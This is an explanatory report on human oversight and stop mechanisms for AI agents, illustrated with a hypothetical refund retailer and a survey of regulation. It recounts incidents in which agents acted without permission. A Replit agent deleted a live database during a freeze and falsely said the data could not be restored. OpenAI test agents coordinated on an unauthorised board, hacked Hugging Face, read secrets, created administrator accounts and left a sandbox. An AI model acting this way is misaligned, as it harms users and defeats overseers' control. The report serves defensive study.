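On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't quickly stop a program that was trading shares by mistake. The program wasn't an AI agent, but it acted without prior approval and far faster than anyone could follow. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an incomplete software update.

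Knight was updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the setting that had once turned on this function. Knight had also moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, so the old function would keep sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares.

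From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function and an error. The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market, producing 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff soon noticed something was wrong because they saw large positions building up at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy.

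Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but this is only a rough guide to what a faster stop would have saved. The loss came from shares Knight was left holding or owing, and larger positions are usually harder to unwind at a good price, so the later minutes may have cost more than the earlier ones.

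An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster than any person could. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes, so a working limit would have tripped almost immediately. Knight had automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some strategies of one trading group.

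### What the trading rules require

US rules already required automatic limits when Knight's program went wrong. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with all of it by the end of November 2011. The rule requires controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

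Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm's controls complied, but their review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if the program that sent orders malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

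A later European Union rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), dates from July 2016 and requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that haven't yet gone through. Firms must also have real-time alerts that appear within five seconds of the event, and a process for acting on them. They must test their contact arrangements so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The European Commission intends the alerts to work alongside checks before an order goes out and after the trade.

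A kill function alone wouldn't have saved Knight, because it would have cancelled only the orders still waiting in the market. The 4 million completed trades would have stood, and Knight would also have had to stop the program from sending more orders. A five-second alert would have helped only a little, because senior staff saw the positions at the open. The automatic limit required by the US rule would probably have helped most, followed by a clear instruction to disconnect first and look for the cause later.

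The refund retailer doesn't need to stop its agents as fast as a stock exchange stops trading. Even if all fifty agents are faulty, the retailer loses about $111 in five seconds. An alert within a minute would be good enough if someone acts on it. Citigroup's trader received many alerts and still took 14 minutes to cancel the order.

### Harm that stopping the agent won't undo

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). A freeze was supposed to prevent changes to the project, and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval.

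The agent later wrote that the deletion had destroyed months of work "in seconds". If that is right, Lemkin had no realistic chance of noticing and stopping it. But the agent's account isn't very reliable, because it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all, in posts that LatestLY reproduces. According to The Stack, Replit's rollback reverses database changes as well as code edits.

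Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The company also improved rollback and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes keep the agent away from live data or make its mistakes reversible. They don't help a person stop it faster, but they are the right approach when a single action can do all the damage.

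In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without permission, and another employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could access sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson told Jyoti Mann of The Information that no one had mishandled user data (*Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*).

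Switching off Meta's agent after it had posted the answer wouldn't have closed the access, because an employee had made the harmful change. Someone had to find that change and reverse it. In such cases, stop time should be measured until the harm ends, even if the agent finished much earlier. The public accounts don't break down the two hours into time spent noticing, deciding and reversing, so it's unclear which part Meta most needed to shorten.

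### The attack on Hugging Face

The longest recorded delay in an AI agent incident may be OpenAI's in July 2026. During internal tests of its models' hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found when they studied the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack.

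The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the timings come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test, and the on-call team advises that stopping it isn't required. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
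| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents are responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins wider containment. |
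| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last workloads that use the main model's family. |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came just over eight days after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for about six days by then, so stopping the tests limited only a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours after its creation.

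OpenAI had better opportunities to prevent the attack. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly identified its source. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. More detection wouldn't have been enough if staff still decided to let the test run, though the important alerts are easier to recognise in hindsight.

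OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching the same behaviour. The system also wasn't running on these tests, although the company already used similar monitoring on much of its other work.

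For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, this rule would have led to a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and paged someone straight away. A half-hour delay would cost the refund retailer $40,000 if all fifty agents were faulty, so the retailer would need a shorter deadline.

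### What a usable stop needs

Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agents without asking a manager who may be asleep. They also need to know when to stop them. The retailer might instruct overseers to pause all refunds if three agents make the same unexplained error within ten minutes, and promise not to penalise anyone who follows this rule, even if the pause proves unnecessary.

Restarting should require separate approval. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after taking the compromised service offline, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The company is now setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The approver needs evidence that the cause is gone, which takes longer to gather than the evidence needed to stop a run.

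The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. A button that only sends the agent an instruction could fail, as the Meta researcher's stop commands to her email agent did. The refund retailer should be able to block payments at the payment system, whatever the agents are doing. These controls need to be on a system the agents can't reach. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

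Staff should test the stop button while agents are running, because a disconnected button looks the same as a working one. They should measure the time from pressing the button to the last action that takes effect. If the payment system has already queued 200 refunds of $80, it could send out another $16,000 after every agent has stopped.

Ending a program doesn't cancel the passwords, keys and temporary passes it has obtained. Another agent may have copies, or the same agent may find them again when it restarts. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but on 19 July agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. An organisation therefore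 needs a record of every credential its agents hold and every account they create, so that it can cancel them all at once.

Stopping an agent mid-task can cause new errors. Suppose a refund agent sends the money first and then marks the order as refunded. If the retailer stops it between these steps, the order will still appear unrefunded when the agent restarts, and the agent will pay the customer again. To prevent this, the retailer can give every refund a unique reference and have the payment system reject any reference it has already processed. Someone also has to take over the unfinished cases, or customers will be left waiting for their refunds.

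Finally, people need a way to undo what the agent did before it stopped. Like the stop, this shouldn't depend on the agent. Lemkin recovered his data only because he tried the rollback even though the agent had said it wouldn't work. Backups should be out of the agent's reach, and staff should practise restoring them. Some harm still can't be undone. Meta could close access to the exposed data, but any employee who had read it would still know what it said.

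### What false stops cost

Stopping agents quickly will sometimes disrupt work needlessly, because some alarms will be false. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, where the alarm was real, gives some idea of how disruptive stopping can be. The company paused some training of its latest models, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

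An overseer who gets an alarm can stop the agents while investigating or let them continue. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, R the hourly loss if a real fault continues and D the hourly cost of keeping sound agents idle. If the investigation takes t hours, continuing has an expected cost of q × R × t, while stopping has an expected cost of (1 − q) × D × t. The overseer should therefore stop the agents when

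q > D ÷ (R + D).

The length of the investigation cancels out, though a fixed cost of restarting would raise the threshold, especially for short investigations.

Suppose each delayed action costs the retailer $2 in staff time and lost goodwill, so idling all fifty agents costs $2,000 an hour. A fault in all of them would cost it $80,000 an hour. The overseer should stop them if there is more than a 2.4% chance that the alarm is real. Even if most of these stops were false alarms, the policy would still save money.

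The threshold is the same for a suspected fault in one agent, as long as the overseer can stop that agent alone. If the only button stops all fifty, the retailer pays $2,000 an hour to prevent a loss of $1,600, and the threshold rises to 56%. An overseer who can stop a single agent, or only its payments, can therefore act on much weaker evidence. The EU regulation similarly requires firms to be able to cancel "any or all" of their orders.

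Automatic stops remove the time a person takes to decide, but their false alarms add up. If software checks the agents once a minute and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will stop them wrongly about 1.4 times a day. If each false alarm idles the agents for half an hour, this costs about $1,440 a day. If a shared fault would otherwise run for eight hours, the automatic stop pays for itself as long as such a fault would occur at least once every 15 months or so. But if an alert overseer would have stopped the agents within ten minutes anyway, the fault would have to occur about every nine days for the automatic stop to pay for itself.

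False stops can also lead people to weaken the mechanism, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking. A milder automatic response can reduce the pressure to do this. OpenAI plans to match its response to the severity of the alert, reserving fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. When an alarm is less certain, the retailer's software could hold refunds for ten minutes while the agents keep answering customers, then release the money if an overseer finds nothing wrong.

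## What do laws and regulators require of human overseers?

The refund retailer may have no legal duty to follow any of this advice, depending on where it operates and what its agents do. European Union law sets detailed duties on human oversight, but the main ones don't apply until December 2027 and won't cover most agents. Singapore's guidance deals with agents directly, but companies don't have to follow it. The UK and the United States rely mostly on general laws and voluntary frameworks.

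### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a lending agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

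*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the system's output correctly,
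- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article therefore requires that live intervention be possible, but not that anyone be watching at any particular moment. It also sets no time limit for stopping a system, whereas the EU's rules for algorithmic trading require alerts within five seconds.

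The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers the second check disproportionate.

The provider's duty on automation bias is limited to making it possible for overseers to stay aware of the problem. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the uneven split of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer handles and whether they also have email to answer. Awareness may not help much, since many students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions from an aid they already underrated.

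*Article 26*, also in the Commission's edition, lists deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks and other regulated financial firms meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

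Neither article sets a schedule for training or explicitly requires proof that overseers catch errors. A regulator could argue that both are implied, since overseers whose skills have faded no longer have the "necessary competence" and can't oversee "effectively". But a deployer could reply that its overseers passed a course when they started. EU law is much more specific about baggage screeners' breaks and recurrent training.

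*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of checking whether a company complies. An inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseer has attended a course, but that overseer could still miss most errors. Testing overseers on realistic cases gives better evidence, but it costs more and may need repeating whenever the system changes. National authorities have started to offer advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

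### Which agents count as high-risk, and from when

The Act has no separate oversight duties for agents. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*, those that businesses most often encounter include hiring, education, credit scoring and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes, but these codes describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine and don't make an agent high-risk.

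| Agent | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is an Annex III use |
| Decides who gets a consumer loan | Yes | So is assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| Controls a safety function in a lift | Yes | It is a safety component of an Annex I product |
| Writes and runs code for a business | No | General software work isn't on either list |
| Pays refunds to customers | No | Neither is ordinary customer service |

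These are typical cases, and the details can change how a system is classified. For example, an Annex III system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. The European Commission has also drafted guidelines for classifying systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Software that monitors the retailer's overseers could be high-risk even though the refund agents aren't. Annex III includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so an AI model that rated how carefully each overseer checked refunds would probably qualify. Software that only counted the planted errors each person caught probably wouldn't be an AI system.

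The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it delayed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into separate machinery rules by August 2028.

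The high-risk duties cover a system already in use before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore introduce a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as the design stayed much the same. This exemption might not last long, since companies often replace the model underneath an agent, but it isn't clear that a new model would always count as a significant change.

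Agents outside the high-risk category are still subject to other laws. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on liability, consumer protection and cybercrime can push developers to build agents that allow appropriate human oversight. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. Rulings like this give companies a reason to catch errors but don't prescribe how to do so.

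### The duty to teach staff about AI

If the refund retailer operates in the EU, it does have one duty under the AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to see to their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way.

The original EU AI Act required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means". The European Parliament and Council justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

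Companies have to take account of what their staff already know and the context in which they will use the AI. The preamble to the Omnibus describes AI literacy as something to develop throughout life. But the article doesn't specify how often anyone needs training, so a short course for new overseers might be enough to comply. The large phishing trials, in which training had little or no benefit, suggest that such a course would do little to keep them careful.

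### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has gone further in adapting its advice to agents. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework offers good practice and doesn't create legal duties.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps while free to interrupt, approve only critical steps, or approve nothing, in which case the actions may be audited later. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. For the retailer, that could mean refunds of more than $500.

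The framework also covers the overseers. IMDA's January version recommended regular audits of whether human oversight was still effective, along with training to preserve workers' basic skills. The May version added monitoring of how often people override agents and how long they take to respond.

These measures could reveal that something is wrong, but they can't show that overseers catch errors. Someone who refuses requests at random can have the same approval and override rates as a perfect overseer. Response times are a little more informative, because nobody can check a refund properly in two seconds, but a long response time may only mean that the overseer was doing something else. An audit would need cases with known answers, such as planted errors, to measure what overseers miss.

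Singapore has a more technical framework for finance called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that take actions such as making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. The framework's three subjects are how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person and what to record about each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*.

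SAFR is designed around the fact that agents often act too fast for people to intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Software therefore assesses each proposed action before it happens, and some actions go to a person. This is closer to an action monitor with escalation than to a person watching a screen. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so banks aren't required to follow it.

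Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should be able to explain what risk each human check controls. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of one banking customer-service agent. The estimate covers only one kind of agent, and MongoDB sells software to companies that build agents. But if oversight costs this much, a bank has good reason to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

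### The UK and the United States

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan to write extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, under which the FCA can penalise a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. The fines against Citigroup show that regulators can enforce rules on controls without an AI law.

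UK financial rules also come closer than the AI Act to requiring repeated checks on overseers. Under the certification regime, firms have had to confirm at least once a year that staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms, among others, are fit for their roles. But a firm could certify someone based on qualifications and conduct without testing whether they notice a malfunctioning algorithm.

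In the United States, the best-known guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, before agents became widespread. It recommends that organisations define and assess their human oversight processes, assess operators' proficiency, and have ways to override or deactivate a system that isn't working as intended. NIST began a project on standards for AI agents in early 2026.

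Some US rules are binding but narrower. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to train and assess people who operate "high-impact" AI, and to provide human oversight. It doesn't apply to private companies that use AI for their own purposes. California's privacy regulations apply to many businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to meet duties such as explaining it to people and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

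Californian businesses can avoid these duties by involving a person in the decision. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't include a test of how many mistakes the reviewer catches.

| Text | Status | Training | Live intervention | Proof that overseers catch errors |
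|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required, with no set frequency | Must be possible | Not explicitly required |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now for all AI systems | Some measures required, with no set frequency | Not covered | Not required |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Recommended, including upkeep of basic skills | Depends on the level of human involvement | Regular audits recommended |
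| SAFR | Voluntary | Not one of its three subjects | Software checks before execution, with escalation to people | Records of decisions, which could support a test |
| UK certification regime | Binding for certain roles in finance | Yearly check of fitness for the role | Covered by separate trading rules | Not required |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Recommended, with assessment of operators | Ways to override or deactivate recommended | Assessment of oversight processes recommended |

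International experts broadly agree on the main principles. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight, checks while the agent is running and the ability to interrupt it. They conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Voluntary frameworks give developers little incentive to use the methods they provide.

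### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Rules like these could make people less safe if they encourage organisations to use systems they would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after examining 41 policies. It goes roughly like this:

1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
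2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of human oversight nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so governments adopt it.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The crash in Tempe illustrates the last step. Investigators criticised both the operator and Uber, which had weakened the other safeguards, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

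Green thinks a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. A critic in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

The harm done by requiring human oversight depends on what would happen without the requirement. Suppose a government would have rejected a flawed benefits algorithm, but adopts it because a reviewer will check its decisions. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, the other 70% now affect people who would otherwise have been spared them. But if the government would have used the algorithm anyway, the same reviewer prevents 30% of the errors. Green's argument is therefore strongest against laws that let an organisation use a system,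 or escape other duties, merely because a person is involved.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. Regulators could check for these conditions, which is a more demanding test than whether an overseer exists.

| Condition | What it means for the refund overseer | Closest duty in the AI Act |
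|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can block a payment before the money leaves | Authority, and the ability to override and stop the system |
| Epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation) | Can see the order, payment and courier records | Ability to understand, monitor and interpret the system |
| Self-control | Isn't too tired or distracted to act on what they know | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" |
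| Fitting intentions | Wants to catch errors, and doesn't earn more by approving them | None in Articles 14 or 26 |

Sterz and colleagues also connect the conditions to moral responsibility, since it is unfair to hold someone responsible for an outcome they couldn't influence or foresee. If the retailer gives its overseers no way to block a payment, it can't reasonably blame them when the payment goes through.

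But the reply doesn't establish that many real overseers meet the conditions. Self-control is especially doubtful, because many attentive and well-motivated people have missed rare signals in experiments. A regulator could reasonably require both Sterz and colleagues' conditions, which show what to look for when oversight fails, and the evidence Green demands, which would help show whether it is failing.

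### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors (2025) propose a stricter limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They arrange AI systems on a scale. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and, higher still, which steps to take. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits set by people.

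Mitchell and her co-authors favour partly autonomous AI agents, over which people keep some control. They argue that the risks to people grow as developers hand over more control. Errors can build up over many steps, an attacker who hijacks the agent can do more with it, and people have fewer chances to intervene. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other sources and found that there was no attack.

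One objection is that rising risk doesn't by itself justify a ban, because the benefits of autonomy might rise too. Another is that the argument relies on people using their remaining control well. The officers in 1980 had independent evidence and strong reason to check it, unlike someone approving their fiftieth command of the day. If overseers rarely catch errors, keeping them in place won't make a powerful agent much safer. But that may strengthen the case for restricting what agents can do, since limits on permissions don't depend on anyone's attention.

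Current law doesn't ban full autonomy outright. Article 14 will in effect rule out high-risk systems that nobody can interrupt, but an agent that isn't high-risk can be as autonomous as its developer likes. IMDA's fourth level also allows agents to work without any approvals.

By Mitchell and her co-authors' definition, the refund agents aren't fully autonomous, even when nobody approves their actions, because they can use only the tools the retailer gives them. Coding agents are closer to full autonomy, since they write and run new code all day. The sandbox and permissions around them keep them from reaching it, but these can fail. When OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox, it briefly had more autonomy than anyone had decided to give it.

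## What does a complete oversight arrangement look like, and how is it tested?

No law specifies exactly how the refund retailer must oversee its fifty agents, so it has to decide which actions a person should check, who should check them and how to test whether that person catches problems. The arrangement below is an illustration. There is some evidence for most of its parts, but nobody has tested them all together.

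### Which actions wait for a person?

The research firm Gartner distinguishes four points at which a person can check an agent's work, according to ITmedia (2026). A person can approve a consequential action before the agent takes it, step in when the agent pauses partway through because it is unsure, release the finished work, or check a sample of completed cases. The third check works only if the organisation can reliably hold the work back until someone releases it.

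The retailer uses all four. It chooses among them based on how much an error would cost, whether anyone could undo it, and how uncertain the case is. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan proposes similar criteria for banks and adds the effect on the customer.

| Action | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery update | Runs freely, and overseers later read 2% of such actions | A mistake costs little and a second message can correct it |
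| Refund of up to $500 | The action monitor checks it and the payment system holds it for 30 minutes | Money is easy to keep but hard to recover once it leaves |
| Refund of more than $500 | An overseer enters an amount before seeing the agent's proposal | One error can cost more than two days of an overseer's wages |
| Refund that the courier's record contradicts, or that the agent is unsure about | Waits for an overseer, whatever the amount | The uncertainty is high and a person can phone the courier |
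| Refunds that total more than the customer paid | The payment system rejects them | The retailer has no reason to pay them |
| Deleting a customer's record | The agent has no tool for it | Nobody could undo it, and refunds don't require it |

A message that promises a refund is held with the refund, because the retailer may have to honour the promise. Overseers also see the refund, the amended order and the message as one case, so they can more easily notice when each step is reasonable but the result isn't.

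The $500 threshold comes from comparing the cost of a check with the losses it prevents. Deciding before seeing the agent's answer takes an overseer about a minute, which costs $0.50. If one refund in 1,000 is seriously wrong and overseers catch 90% of those, the check pays for itself when a typical error loses more than about $556. In a McKinsey survey described in CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, 72% of customers who used AI would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it could approve alone at $500. That cap reflects what customers are comfortable with, which may differ from where the risk lies.

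### Who is on duty?

About 20 actions an hour are refunds of more than $500, and deciding all of them takes 20 minutes. If the monitor were as accurate on refunds as Claude Code's monitor was in Anthropic's own tests, it would escalate about five actions an hour, four of which would be sound actions. Reviewing these five at five minutes each takes another 25 minutes. Reading a random 2% of all actions takes ten minutes.

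This adds up to 55 minutes of work every hour, so the retailer puts two overseers on duty. One handles the approvals and escalations while the other reads the random sample, practises or rests. They swap every half hour.

| When | What overseers do |
|---|---|
| Start of a shift | Judge 40 practice refunds, half of them wrong, with feedback on each |
| Every half hour | Swap places |
| Twice a day, at random times | One of them meets a planted error in the live queue |
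| Every week | Each decides 30 refunds from the original records, without the agent, and gets feedback on those with known answers |
| Every month | Rehearse a stop, while a colleague changes the mix of planted errors |

Shifts are staggered so that someone is always watching the queue during the practice refunds. The frequencies are guesses, because nobody has established how often overseers need these measures.

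Each alert goes to the overseer on the queue, and then to the other overseer if nobody opens it within two minutes. The software groups alerts that share a cause, which should keep one fault from producing hundreds of separate warnings, and shows the total amount at risk. Either overseer can stop a single agent or block all payments without asking anyone. A payments engineer and a manager who has no target for clearing refunds must both agree to a restart.

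The monitor blocks each refund it escalates, and the overseer's main job is to release the correct ones. A careless overseer could make this part of the arrangement worse than having no overseer, by releasing wrong refunds that the monitor had stopped. But without an overseer, about 96 customers a day would lose refunds they were owed. The retailer therefore keeps an escalated refund blocked until the overseer has entered the correct amount and opened the evidence for it.

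### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has some of the best-documented arrangements of this kind, because companies that want to automate medical decisions there agree on terms with the state. One company, Legion, uses AI to renew prescriptions for drugs such as antidepressants. The AI can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks.

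Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a similar pilot by Doctronic, which covers about 190 common medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a third company, Nolla, goes further by letting its AI write new prescriptions, though only for eight topical acne treatments. Doctors check less as each pilot progresses.

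| Pilot | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000, then a random monthly sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug class | About 10%, at random |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 every week, then at least 10% every month |

The retailer's table of actions applies the same rules to an agent in its first week and its hundredth, so the retailer could improve it by adding phases like Utah's. After every change of model, overseers could approve the first 250 refunds of any size, review the next 1,000 after they are issued, and then return to the table. Someone outside the refund team should approve each move to the next phase. August AI and Expect Fitness, which also run pilots in Utah, need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

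A system can pass an early phase by chance even if its true disagreement rate is above the limit. Legion must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time. It would almost certainly fail the next phase, which requires more than 99% agreement, but by then it would be sending prescriptions before anyone reviewed them.

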